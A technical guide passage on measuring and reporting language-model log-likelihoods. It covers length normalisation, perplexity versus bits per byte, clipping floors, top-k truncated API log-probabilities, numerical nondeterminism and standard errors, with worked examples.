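Oostermeijer reports that Bayesian accuracy had consistently less length bias than both plain and length-normalised accuracy, across benchmarks and with different numbers of solved examples in the prompt. It needs no extra runs of the model. However, less bias doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy. The method also removes only linear effects of length, so some bias will remain if each extra token lowers the score by less than the one before.

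Length is only one of the superficial features of answer options that can affect a score. *Choices Speak Louder than Questions* finds that log-likelihood scoring is vulnerable to these features with or without length normalisation. It proposes a score that isolates the effect of the question, which stayed stable when the researchers modified the options.

Researchers who write their own tests can avoid much of the problem by making the options equally long. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026), which tests whether models can tell the numerical precision they run at, uses options such as "16-bit" that share a format and a token count, and compares plain sums. *Evalita-LLM* found no significant difference between plain and normalised accuracy for prompts whose answers had comparable lengths. But a tokeniser that the researchers did not check may split the same options into unequal numbers of tokens.

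### Perplexity and bits per byte

For whole documents, researchers usually report an average over all the text. The most common is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token. With L for each document's log-likelihood and N for its number of tokens:

PPL = exp(−ΣL / ΣN)

A model that always guesses uniformly among k tokens has a perplexity of k, because each token has log-probability −ln k and the average negative log-likelihood is ln k. A model with a perplexity of 17 is therefore as uncertain, on average, as a uniform guess among 17 tokens.

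Perplexities per token are hard to compare between models with different tokenisers, because a tokeniser that cuts text into smaller pieces makes each piece easier to predict. Bits per byte avoids this by dividing by the length of the original text, B, in bytes:

BPB = −ΣL / (ln 2 × ΣB) = (ΣN / ΣB) × log₂ PPL

The two forms are equal because log₂ PPL is the number of bits per token and ΣN / ΣB is the number of tokens per byte.

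The first form needs exactly one minus sign to make the result positive. Biderman and colleagues print it with two, which would make every result negative. Their second formula, which uses perplexity, is correct, and so is the code in the Harness's documentation. In the bridge example, the two answers have a combined log-likelihood of −11.4 nats over 4 tokens and 23 bytes before training. The formula with one minus sign gives 0.715 bits per byte, and the perplexity formula gives the same result (4/23 × log₂ 17.3 = 0.715). The formula with two minus signs gives −0.715.

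The word "perplexity" does not tell a reader what the researcher divided by:

| Divisor | Count | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 4 | 17.3 | 8.0 |
| Bytes | 23 | 1.64 | 1.43 |
| Items | 2 | 299 | 63 |

Perplexity per word would equal perplexity per token here because every word is one token. For short continuations, lm-evaluation-harness divides by the number of items to compute the score it calls "perplexity". It averages the items' log-likelihoods regardless of their length, then takes the exponential of the negative of that average. The harness gives its scores for whole documents more explicit names, such as word_perplexity and byte_perplexity.

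### Checking a published pair of perplexities

People do confuse the divisors in practice. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), a shared format and database for evaluation results, compared two sets of perplexities on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. One set came from the evaluation script of GPTQ, a model compression method, and the other from the Harness.

| Model | Per token (GPTQ script) | Per word (Harness) |
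|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 12.29 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 8.79 |

Researchers use WikiText perplexity to measure how much compression damages a model. If someone took the original Llama's score from the first column and the compressed model's score from the second, perplexity would appear to rise by at least 61% even if compression had done no damage. The gap between OPT and Llama also depends on the unit, since OPT's perplexity is twice Llama's per token but only 1.4 times Llama's per word.

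Batzner and colleagues state that the total log-likelihood is identical in both columns and that only the divisor differs. This has a consequence that readers can calculate. If the total is the same, the logarithm of each perplexity is that total divided by the number of tokens or words, so

tokens per word = ln(perplexity per word) / ln(perplexity per token)

This ratio is 2.174 / 1.699 = 1.28 for Llama-2-7B and 2.509 / 2.385 = 1.05 for OPT-6.7B. The models have different tokenisers, so the ratios should differ. For these values to hold, Llama's tokeniser would have to produce about 22% more tokens than OPT's on the same text.

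Checking these ratios requires the number of tokens each model scored and the number of words the Harness counted. The paper's appendix on this comparison describes where the records came from but doesn't give the counts. Without them, the ratios aren't evidence of an error. A word count can also depend on details such as whether punctuation marks with spaces around them count as words. Counting them would lower the ratio. If the actual counts gave different ratios, the two total log-likelihoods probably differed slightly, for instance because the two programs divided the articles into different windows. Publishing the total log-likelihood and the counts beside each perplexity would let any reader check.

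### Combining items

Most papers report one number for a whole test, and there are several ways to calculate it. Suppose A and B are the correct answers to two separate test items, and a second training run changes A's score to −3.4 and B's to −7.0. Compared with the untrained model, the second run makes A less likely and B more likely.

| Combined score | Before training | First run | Second run |
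|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-likelihood, in nats | −5.70 | −4.15 | −5.20 |
| Mean probability | 2.50% | 6.86% | 1.71% |
| Bits per byte, ratio of sums | 0.715 | 0.521 | 0.652 |
| Bits per byte, mean of ratios | 0.860 | 0.600 | 0.879 |

The first run looks like an improvement on every row (lower is better for bits per byte). The second looks like an improvement by mean log-likelihood and the ratio of sums, but looks worse by mean probability and the mean of ratios.

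The two versions of bits per byte differ in how much weight they give to long answers. The ratio of sums divides the total log-likelihood by the total number of bytes. Every byte counts equally, so B, with 19 of the 23 bytes, has 83% of the weight. The mean of ratios divides within each item and then averages, so each item has half the weight. The Harness calls the mean of ratios bpb and the ratio of sums bits_per_byte, names that are easy to confuse.

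Mean log-likelihood and mean probability are sensitive to different items. A mean of probabilities mostly reflects items that the model already finds likely. Doubling B's probability from 0.022% would barely affect it, while a small drop in A's probability would affect it more. A mean of log-likelihoods changes by the same amount when any item's probability doubles, whatever its starting value, so a few very unlikely answers can dominate it.

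Even the sentence "training made the correct answers x times as likely on average" can be read in at least three ways. For the first run, x is 2.7 if it is the ratio of the mean probabilities, 4.7 if it is the geometric mean of the two ratios (the exponential of the mean log change), and 5.4 if it is their ordinary mean.

*LUMOS* (2026), which traces knowledge from training data to a model's answers, normalises for length by exponentiating each correct answer's average log-probability per token, then averages the results over items. On the bridge items this gives 5.5% before training, 12.9% after the first run and 6.5% after the second, so the second run counts as an improvement again. These percentages are not the probabilities that the model would give the answers. After the first run, B's normalised probability is 12.2%, but the model would begin a reply with " a structural fault" only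 0.18% of the time.

### Weighting by item or by subject

Many tests, such as MMLU with its 14,042 questions in 57 subjects, have parts of unequal size. A micro average weights each question equally, while a macro average weights each subject's accuracy equally. Biderman and colleagues call the micro average correct because MMLU's official script uses it. Gu and colleagues follow the developers of Llama 3 in using the macro average, which they say better represents the range of subjects.

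They also disagree about how much this matters. Biderman and colleagues write that the choice moves results by several percentage points, while Gu and colleagues found that it generally makes little difference. Both can be right for different models, because the gap depends on whether accuracy is related to subject size:

micro − macro = covariance(subject size, subject accuracy) / average subject size

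If a model does equally well on large and small subjects, the covariance between subject size and accuracy is zero, and the micro and macro averages are equal. In an extreme case, a model scores 50% on a subject with 1,500 questions and 90% on one with 100 questions, which gives a micro average of 52.5% and a macro average of 70%. The gap can vary between models, so mixing the two averages in one comparison can reverse a ranking.

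Averages over different question formats need another adjustment, because guessing succeeds more often when there are fewer options. *Anosognosia in LLMs* combines one format with two options and two formats with three, and corrects each accuracy for chance before averaging. The usual correction is

(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

With this correction, an accuracy of 60% becomes 0.20 with two options and 0.40 with three.

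The average also depends on which items are included. To save computation, Gu and colleagues score 1,000 of HellaSwag's 10,042 questions. They publish the random seed used to select them, so another team can average over the same questions.

For the two bridge items, this description would be enough: "Bits per byte of the correct answer, computed as total negative log-likelihood in bits divided by total UTF-8 bytes, counting the leading space, over 2 items and 23 bytes." If the paper also lists each item's log-likelihood, token count and byte count, readers can compute any of the other averages.

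## What was done with very small or missing probabilities?

A few very unlikely answers can dominate a mean log-likelihood, so researchers often clip, which means replacing every value beyond a chosen limit with the limit itself (a lower limit is called a floor). Sometimes the value is missing because the interface to the model returns probabilities for only the most likely tokens, and the researcher has to choose a substitute. These choices can affect the result more than the training under study does. In the bridge example, they can turn B's gain of 2.1 nats into a loss of 0.2 or a gain of 9,995.6.

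### Why researchers clip

Computers can round a model's very small probabilities down to zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, and one infinite value makes a whole sum or mean infinite. In *How to obtain the logprob of a specified token in a step?*, a thread on the forum of vLLM, a program for running language models, a user posted 20 token probabilities, 17 of which were exactly 0.0. Sampling settings that discard unlikely tokens can also produce zeros. Researchers can avoid the rounding by working with log-probabilities throughout.

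When a person or a model states a probability in words, that probability can be exactly zero. Someone who declares an outcome certain and is wrong gets an infinitely bad log score, which *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) counts as a drawback for training forecasters. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) covers AI agents, whose stated confidence often clusters near 0.95 or 1.00. It clips every probability to between 0.000001 and 0.999999 before taking the logarithm, which limits the penalty for any single forecast to 13.8 nats.

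Finite values can also distort the mean. If 99 test items each gain 0.1 nats and one gains 20, the mean gain is about 0.3 nats, and two thirds of it comes from one item. If that item contains a typing error that the model has learned to predict, the mean mostly measures the effect of the error. Clipping limits how much any one item can contribute, but it also limits items whose large changes are real.

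### Tokens, sequences and differences

A researcher can clip each token's log-probability, the whole continuation's log-likelihood, or the change between two conditions. With f, F and D for the limits:

token floor: L = Σ max(log p(token), f)

sequence floor: L = max(Σ log p(token), F)

limit on the change: change = min(L₁ − L₀, D)

The last formula limits only gains, and losses would need a second limit. In the bridge example, which continuation gained more depends on the rule used.

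| Rule | A's gain | B before → after | B's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 1.0 | −8.4 → −6.3 | 2.1 |
| Token floor of −5.0 | 1.0 | −7.9 → −6.3 | 1.6 |
| Sequence floor at probability 0.001 (−6.91) | 1.0 | −6.91 → −6.3 | 0.61 |
| Limit of 1.0 on each token's gain | 1.0 | −8.4 → −6.3 | 1.6 |
| Limit of 1.0 on the total gain | 1.0 | −8.4 → −6.3 | 1.0 |

B gained about twice as much as A without clipping, but A gained more with the sequence floor. The result also depends on where the floor is set. If it were set at a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.001, B would keep its full gain of 2.1, because −8.4 is above that floor.

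A token floor can reverse the direction of a change. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the first token in a two-token answer from −1.0 to −1.5 and raises that of the second from −9.0 to −6.0. The answer's log-likelihood rises by 2.5 nats. With a token floor of −5.0, both values for the second token become −5.0, and the log-likelihood appears to fall by 0.5 nats. A sequence floor cannot reverse the change for a single answer, although it can shrink it to zero. It also affects long answers more than short ones, since each extra token lowers the log-likelihood.

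The result also depends on whether the floor is applied before or after length normalisation. B's average before training is −2.8 per token, so a floor of −5.0 applied to that average would change nothing, but applying the same floor to each token first reduces B's total gain by half a nat.

When the floor is applied also matters if researchers pool several outcomes. In FluSight, a competition run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, teams divide their probability among ranges of possible flu activity. *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno* gives the scoring rule as max(−10, log p), where p is the total probability of all the ranges that count as correct, so the floor is applied after the sum. Suppose ten ranges count as correct and a team gave each a probability of 0.00001. The total is 0.0001 and the score is −9.2, above the floor. Raising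 each probability to the floor before adding would give −7.7. Researchers who pool several spellings of a language model's answer must also choose whether to apply the floor before or after adding.

### What clipping costs

Clipping removes differences between the probabilities of rare events, and measuring those differences is often the reason for using likelihoods. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the log score when the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities matters. With a floor at 0.001, a harmful reply whose probability rose from one in a million to one in two thousand would show no change.

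A floor can also reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. The plain log score is proper, but *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* points out that FluSight's version, with its floor of −10, is not. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training language models to forecast events, makes the same point about a log score with a floor on probabilities.

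An example shows why. Suppose a forecaster gives one outcome a probability of 91% and each of 100 others 0.09%, and the scoring rule has a floor at 0.001, or 0.1%. The expected scores are:

honest report: 0.91 × ln 0.91 + 0.09 × ln 0.001 = −0.71

claiming certainty: 0.91 × ln 1 + 0.09 × ln 0.001 = −0.62

The forecaster scores better by putting all its probability on one outcome, because the unlikely outcomes score the same at 0.09% as at zero. This case is realistic, since language models often spread some probability thinly over thousands of tokens.

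Clipping small probabilities to a floor does the most harm when the score is a training reward, because training would push the model towards overconfidence. A clipped score can also rank an overconfident finished model above a well-calibrated one, even though a finished model can't adjust its probabilities to suit the floor.

Some proper scores need no floor. The Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, has a finite worst value, and Ye and colleagues used it for their main experiments. But it hides changes in small probabilities as much as a clipped log score does. If B is the correct answer, training makes it eight times as likely but improves the Brier score by only 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* reports the log score alongside two bounded ones, so readers can see whether a conclusion depends on extreme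 probabilities.

### Interfaces that return only the top tokens

Researchers can read the probability of every token when they run a model themselves, but usually not when they use a company's online interface. In December 2025, Chauvin and colleagues reported testing every endpoint (one model served by one provider) on OpenRouter, a gateway to models from many providers. Of the 710 endpoints that responded, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities. Fireworks AI and Azure returned them for 5 tokens per position, xAI for 8 and the other providers for 20. Returning log-probabilities for only k tokens per position is called top-k truncation.

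Truncation is sometimes avoidable. According to the automated answers in the vLLM thread, the program's limit of 20 is a default that users can raise to the size of the whole vocabulary, though the program then runs much more slowly.

According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for developers, a token outside the 20 most likely gets a log-probability of −9999.0 "to signify that the token is very unlikely". This number marks a missing value, and software that treats it as a measurement will produce absurd results. If " structural" had the marker before training and its real value of −4.0 afterwards, B's gain would be 9,995.6 nats. One marker in a text of 1,000 tokens would multiply the text's perplexity by about 22,000.

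A missing token need not be especially unlikely, either. In *Logprob Value of -9999 in API Responses*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user posted the log-probabilities for a model-written poem in which the chosen word " are" was listed at −9999. The twentieth most likely token at that position had −5.77, so the real probability of " are" could have been as high as 0.3%. Another user, writing soon after the −9999 marker appeared in March 2025, found it on ordinary punctuation in structured data. Such punctuation is usually easy to predict, so some of those early markers may have come from a fault.

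The marker no longer applies to OpenAI's newest models, although the company's reference page still described it in June 2026. *Using GPT-6.2*, OpenAI's November 2026 guide, tells developers to leave out the settings that request log-probabilities because the models don't support them. Support already varied in the preceding generation. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user got five alternatives per position from GPT-5.1, but requests for more than one failed on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. A later test returned all 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 but failed on its smaller version.

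### Stand-ins for missing values

Researchers have filled in missing probabilities in several ways. Suppose the bridge researchers used an interface that returns only the 20 most likely tokens. Before training, " structural" had a log probability of −5.5, just below the lowest returned value of −5.2, so it was left out. After training, it was among the 20.

| Stand-in for " structural" before training | Value | B's gain |
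|---|---|---|
| True value, for comparison | −5.5 | 2.1 |
| Lowest returned value | −5.2 | 1.8 |
| Lowest returned value minus 2 | −7.2 | 3.8 |
| Logarithm of 0.00001 | −11.5 | 8.1 |
| −100 | −100 | 96.6 |
| −9999 | −9999 | 9,995.6 |

Chauvin and colleagues used the lowest returned value, because the true value can't be higher. The vLLM thread suggests −100 or −9999.

*VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) used −11.5 when Gemini 2.5 Flash, rating answers from 1 to 5, returned no log-probability for one of the ratings. A fixed substitute can be inaccurate because the cutoff varies from one position to the next. In the poem on OpenAI's forum, the twentieth value was −4.9 at one position and −30.25 at another. At the first position, −11.5 could be several nats too low, and at the second it would make the missing token more likely than 19 of the 20 tokens returned.

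*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) compares how surprising models find published stories and their own continuations. When a token's log probability was missing, the study used the lowest returned log probability minus 2. Human text had more missing tokens, so this stand-in could have affected the result. Sui argues that it makes the reported gap an underestimate, because most missing tokens in natural text are far less likely than the stand-in implies. That is plausible for a token ranked 1,000th, but the token ranked 21st is probably less than 2 nats below the 20th, so the stand-in is too low for such tokens. Using the lowest returned value itself would have guaranteed that the human text was at least as surprising as reported.

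Sui also argues that stand-ins cancel in pointwise mutual information when a token is missing both with and without the story as context, because the same value enters both terms. But each stand-in depends on the twentieth value in its own context. These values will usually differ, and the result then measures the change in the cutoff between contexts.

### Missing values as censored data

When a token falls outside the top k, its exact log-probability is missing, but it is at most the lowest value returned. Statisticians call such a value censored, like the reading from a thermometer that stops at −20 degrees when the temperature is lower.

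Dropping censored items would bias the result, because they are missing due to the low probability the model assigns them. In the bridge example, dropping B lowers the average gain from 1.55 nats to 1.0.

It is better to work out what the cutoffs imply, where c₀ is the lowest value returned before training and c₁ is the lowest returned after.

| Token before | Token after | What is known about its change |
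|---|---|---|
| Returned | Returned | Exactly L₁ − L₀ |
| Missing | Returned | At least L₁ − c₀ |
| Returned | Missing | At most c₁ − L₀ |
| Missing | Missing | Nothing, including its direction |

In the 20-token example, " structural" rose by at least −4.0 − (−5.2) = 1.2 nats. The other two tokens contributed 0.6, so B gained at least 1.8. This is the figure that the lowest-value replacement gave, and it is correct as long as the paper calls it a lower bound. (If L₁ were below c₀, the bound would be negative and the direction of the token's change unknown.)

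When both values are missing, the same replacement can make a gain look like a loss. Suppose the interface returned only the top five tokens, with cutoffs of −3.0 before training and −3.8 after. The token " structural" is outside the top five both times. Replacing its missing values with the cutoffs makes B appear to lose 0.2 nats, going from −5.9 to −6.1, when it actually gained 2.1.

The probabilities that the interface did return can sometimes tighten a bound. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), which compares models' survey answers with those of the public, uses this upper limit for a missing answer:

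p(missing) ≤ min(lowest returned probability, 1 − sum of returned probabilities)

If the returned tokens add up to 99.9%, a missing one can have at most 0.1%, however high the lowest returned value is.

*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) adapts this method for questions with several missing answers. It divides the leftover probability equally among them, subject to a cap, and then rescales the probabilities of all the options to add up to one. The paper acknowledges that an equal share does not bound any answer's true probability, as one missing answer could have most of the leftover. If no answer has a usable probability, the paper gives every answer the same probability. Readers could not distinguish such questions from ones where the model actually gave the answers equal probabilities, so a paper that does this should count the questions with no usable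 probabilities separately.

### Reporting bounds

A paper can report a bound instead of a number: "B gained at least 1.8 nats, or became at least 6.0 times as likely." Truncation leaves the log change with no upper limit, but the change in percentage points is limited on both sides because a probability can't fall below zero. B's probability was between 0 and 0.030% before training and 0.184% afterwards, so truncation leaves little uncertainty about the gain, which was between 0.15 and 0.18 percentage points.

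If some gains are only lower bounds, so is their mean. Suppose five items have gains of 0.2, 0.6, 1.0, at least 1.8 and at least 3.0 nats. The mean gain is at least 1.32 nats. The median is 1.0 nats whatever the exact values of the last two gains, so the median is often more informative when interfaces truncate the probabilities they return. If any item's probability is missing both before and after training, the mean gain has no bound, and the paper should report how many such items there were.

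If the floor is at or above every cutoff, clipped results don't depend on the missing values. The log-probability of " structural" was below −5.2 before training, so a token floor of −5.0 replaces it with −5.0 whatever its exact value, and B's clipped gain is exactly 1.6. Another team whose interface returned 50 tokens would get the same gain.

Researchers can also leave missing probabilities unfilled, as *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) does. It reads the probabilities of numerical answers from the top five tokens and reports, for each experimental condition, how much probability the valid answers among them cover. It flags conditions with coverage below 90% and excludes them from analyses that need the full distribution. A model that spreads its probability over many answers is more likely to fall below 90%, so the remaining conditions will overrepresent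 confident models. Readers therefore need to know how many conditions were excluded and for which models.

### What to disclose

The following entries cover the bridge study with a token floor of −5.0 and an interface that returns 20 tokens.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Limit | −5.0 nats |
| Stage | Each token's log-probability, before summing and subtracting |
| Values clipped | 1 of 4 tokens before training, 0 of 4 after |
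| Tokens returned per position | 20 |
| Missing values | " structural" before training, where the lowest returned value was −5.2 |
| Treatment of missing values | Known to be below the floor, so replaced with the floor |
| Mean gain with clipping | 1.30 nats |
| Mean gain without clipping | At least 1.40 nats |

The paper should report the number of clipped values separately for each condition, because a floor that affects only one condition shifts the difference between them. If the paper uses a stand-in value instead of a bound, it should give the value, or the rule for calculating it, and record which tokens received it. Otherwise a later reader could mistake a stand-in such as −11.5 for a log probability the model returned.

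## How closely should a rerun agree?

Suppose a second team repeats the bridge study and finds that " a structural fault" gained 2.0 nats, where the original paper reported 2.1. The difference could come from rounding, or the two teams could have measured different things. To tell which, a reader needs to know how much the result varies when nothing important has changed.

### Which log-probability the software returns

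Two programs can return different quantities under the name "log-probability". By default, V1 of vLLM returns values computed from the model's raw output, before temperature, penalties or filtering. The logprobs-mode setting switches to the values after those steps, or to logits. The user guide lists the default as a change from the previous version, so the same script could return different quantities after an upgrade.

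Because temperature divides the logits, a token's log-probability at temperature T depends on the original probabilities p as follows:

log p_T(token) = log p(token) / T − log Σ p(each token)^(1/T)

At T = 0.5, the first term is twice the original log-probability, and the sum is over the squared probabilities. Suppose that sum is 0.10 both before and after training, and that the raw logit of " ice" rises from 14.0 to 16.5.

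| vLLM mode, at temperature 0.5 | " ice" before → after | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| raw_logprobs (default) | −3.0 → −2.0 | 1.0 |
| processed_logprobs | −3.7 → −1.7 | 2.0 |
| raw_logits | 14.0 → 16.5 | 2.5 |
| processed_logits | 28.0 → 33.0 | 5.0 |

Only the default gives the model's own gain of 1.0 nats. A low temperature exaggerates the differences between tokens, which doubles the gain here. The logits also exaggerate the gain, because training can raise all of them together without changing any probability.

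Processed values also reflect filters that remove unlikely tokens and rescale the rest. If the remaining tokens held 95% of the probability, each one's log-probability rises by 0.05 nats, while a removed token's becomes minus infinity. The probability of " structural" was 0.4% before training and 1.8% after, so a filter could remove it from the "before" scores but not the "after" scores, making B's gain infinite. Scoring the same text at two temperatures is a quick test for processing, because raw log-probabilities should stay the same.

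Some programs also alter the prompt. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) compared a reference, Hugging Face's transformers library, with five other programs for running models. One of them, Ollama, added a beginning-of-text token even when told not to change the prompt, and by default it penalised tokens that had already appeared. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 61.9% on a school mathematics test under Ollama and 78.5% under the reference. Removing the extra token raised the Ollama score by 7.4 points, and turning off the penalty raised it by 11.7. These scores come from generated answers, but an extra token at the start changes the context, so it can also change every log-probability after it.

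### Why the order of additions matters

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. A language model adds up thousands of products to compute each internal value, so adding them in a different order can change the logits slightly.

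The size of the rounding error depends on the number format. Most models run in BF16, a 16-bit format that stores 7 binary digits after the leading one. FP16, also 16-bit, stores 10, and the 32-bit FP32 stores 23. Fuadi, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models* that neighbouring BF16 values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. A logit in that range can therefore change only in steps of 0.125 nats.

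FP16 has finer steps than BF16 but cannot hold numbers above 65,504. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) reports that when three 12-billion-parameter models exceeded that limit, all 1,444 log-probabilities came back as "not a number", without an error message. A program that simply recorded scores would have marked every item wrong.

Researchers disagree about why the order changes from run to run. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, attribute it to the scheduling of parallel threads on the graphics processor (GPU). Horace He disputes this in a 2025 Thinking Machines post, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, because repeating one matrix multiplication a thousand times on a GPU gave identical results every time. He argues that the usual cause is batch size, the number of requests the software processes together.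 The software splits its sums differently for small and large batches, and the batch size on a shared server depends on how many other people are using it.

Later measurements mostly support He. In *Factorized Context Attention* (2026), repeated runs matched exactly, but processing eight sequences at a time instead of one changed the scores of answer options. In *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?*, Lu and Ni (2026) compared batches of 8 and 256 while keeping the choice of kernels fixed. Kernels are the small programs that run each operation on the GPU. Between the two batch sizes, 99.3% of token log-probabilities agreed. Batch size therefore seems to matter mainly when it changes which kernels run or how they split their sums.

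### How large the numerical error is

The best-known study of the problem mainly measured generated answers. Yuan and colleagues ran four models in 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. Each model always output the most likely token, so it should have produced the same text in every configuration. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations on AIME'24, a mathematics competition.

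| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.2 points | 5.7 points | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 points | 0 | 0 |

The DeepSeek model writes long chains of reasoning, and one changed token can change everything after it. Scoring a fixed answer avoids this problem because rounding can't change the text. The figures are therefore weak evidence about the error in a log-likelihood.

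In one of the study's examples, the first run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% at the point where the two runs diverged, and the second gave them 46.64% and 46.65%. The gap between their log-probabilities was 0.125 in the first run and almost zero in the second, while the gaps between the other listed tokens barely changed. A change of one BF16 step in the logit of "know" would explain both this pattern and the 0.06-nat drop in the token's log-probability.

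Other researchers have measured the error across many tokens, often as a KL divergence. This is the average difference in log-probability between two set-ups, over tokens drawn from one of them. Increases and decreases largely cancel in that average, so it looks much smaller than the typical error. When the errors are small,

typical shift in a token's log-probability ≈ √(2 × KL per token)

| Comparison | Model | KL divergence | Typical shift per token |
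|---|---|---|---|
| Different order of additions (Lu and Ni) | Qwen3-8B | 0.17–0.22 nats per 768 tokens | 0.02 nats |
| NVIDIA and AMD GPUs (Fuadi and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00022 nats per token | 0.02 nats |
| NVIDIA and AMD GPUs (Fuadi and colleagues) | Jais 8B | 0.0071 nats per token | 0.12 nats |

*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) reports a typical difference of 0.026 between a small model's logits in BF16 and FP16, which is similar to the first two rows. Pape and colleagues found errors mostly below 0.01 nats between programs, but they used FP16 and measured only the model's most likely token. Small numerical errors barely change the log probability of a token whose probability is near 1, so their figure could understate the error for an unlikely answer.

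An error of 0.02 nats per token is negligible beside B's gain of 2.1, but errors accumulate over long texts. Lu and Ni's figure implies a typical shift of about 0.6 nats in the total for a 768-token sequence. That would matter in a study that reports a gain of half a nat on whole documents.

The 0.02 figure is not safe to assume for every model. The shift for Jais was about six times as large, although a few badly affected positions could account for much of that average. In *Factorized Context Attention*, the change in batch size moved option scores by a median of 0.25 and by as much as 1.75. If those scores are plain logits, part of the movement may be common to all the options, and that part would not affect probabilities. Some answers also changed, but the net change in accuracy was at most three questions out of 225.

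Researchers can reduce the error by computing in FP32. On Jais, this cut the KL divergence from the NVIDIA reference by 37%, but the run took about three times as long. Keeping one type of layer in BF16 preserved nearly all of the improvement at 1.3 times the original runtime.

They can also use batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Willison (2025) notes that He's code includes a demo of Qwen3-8B running deterministically under vLLM. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding such kernels to SGLang, another program for running models. In Lu and Ni's tests, vLLM's version ran at 0.55 times the normal speed when serving 32 requests at once and 0.81 times when scoring supplied text. Its results still differed from those of the ordinary kernels by the usual amount. Batch invariance makes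 a measurement repeatable on one system, but doesn't make the measurement more accurate or guarantee the same number on another type of GPU.

### Models and test items that change

A team that measures a model through a company's online service cannot control the kernels or be sure that the model stays the same. Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes across 29 endpoints. Thirty-four of the suspected changes were in models with public weights, which users might expect to be stable. None of the 19 OpenAI endpoints showed a change.

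Nobody has confirmed these changes. Two of the four providers known to have been asked did not reply. The other two declined to give details, though one of them, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly. The method also cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware.

The true number could be higher because the rule for flagging a change was strict. Chauvin and colleagues averaged each token's log-probability over 24 hourly requests, did the same for the next 24, and took the mean absolute difference. They reported a change only if this difference exceeded 1.0 nat and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Their laboratory test is far more sensitive and can detect a single step of fine-tuning. It pools the results from two periods, shuffles them into two random groups many times, and counts how often the groups differ by as much as the real periods did.

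The suspected changes average 0.86 per endpoint per year. If they occurred at random at that rate, a rerun six months after the original study would have about a one-in-three chance of using a changed endpoint.

The test items can also change. Batzner and colleagues reran 14 benchmarks from HELM, Stanford's evaluation software, on three models and compared the results with the official records. They matched items by a code computed from each prompt and its reference answer. On the Entity-Matching benchmark, the rerun and the official records each had 1,000 items with the same ID numbers, but none of the items had the same content.

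The cause was a change in pandas, a software library for handling tables. HELM merges two tables of products, selects rows with a fixed random seed and numbers them in order. A newer version of pandas returned the merged rows in a different order, so the same seed selected different products. Anyone who had matched items by number would have compared scores for unrelated questions. In a likelihood study, that would mean subtracting the log-likelihood of an answer to one question from that of an answer to another question.

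Another discrepancy came from the service that ran the model. On a reasoning benchmark, the official record for Pythia-6.9B contained only empty answers, all scored zero. The model had begun each answer with a line break, which HELM treated as a signal to stop. The official run probably used an online provider, while the rerun used a local copy of the model and produced text.

### Would other questions show the same gain?

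Even a perfect rerun confirms the result only for the same questions. Readers usually want to know about all questions of that kind, and the test is just a sample of them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives standard errors that estimate how far the average would typically move with a fresh sample.

Likelihoods have an advantage here because they contain no noise from sampling the model's answers. In one of Miller's examples, using the probability of the correct answer instead of grading one sampled answer removes two thirds of the variance.

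Suppose A and B are the correct answers to two of four questions, and the researchers score each question in two wordings.

| Question | First wording, before → after | Second wording, before → after | Gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (answer A) | −3.0 → −2.0 | −3.4 → −2.2 | 1.0, 1.2 |
| 2 (answer B) | −8.4 → −6.3 | −8.0 → −6.1 | 2.1, 1.9 |
| 3 | −5.0 → −4.8 | −5.4 → −5.4 | 0.2, 0.0 |
| 4 | −1.8 → −1.1 | −2.2 → −1.3 | 0.7, 0.9 |

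The mean gain is 1.0 nats. Treating the scores before and after training as two separate samples gives a standard error of about 1.2, which is larger than the gain. Most of that comes from some answers being much less likely than others, both before and after. Working with each prompt's gain, d, removes it:

paired standard error = √[Σ(d − mean d)² / (n(n − 1))] = √[3.80 / (8 × 7)] = 0.26

But this treats the eight prompts as independent, while two wordings of one question give similar gains. A clustered standard error adds up the deviations within each question before squaring:

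clustered standard error = (1/n) × √[Σ (sum of deviations within a question)²] = √7.44 / 8 = 0.34

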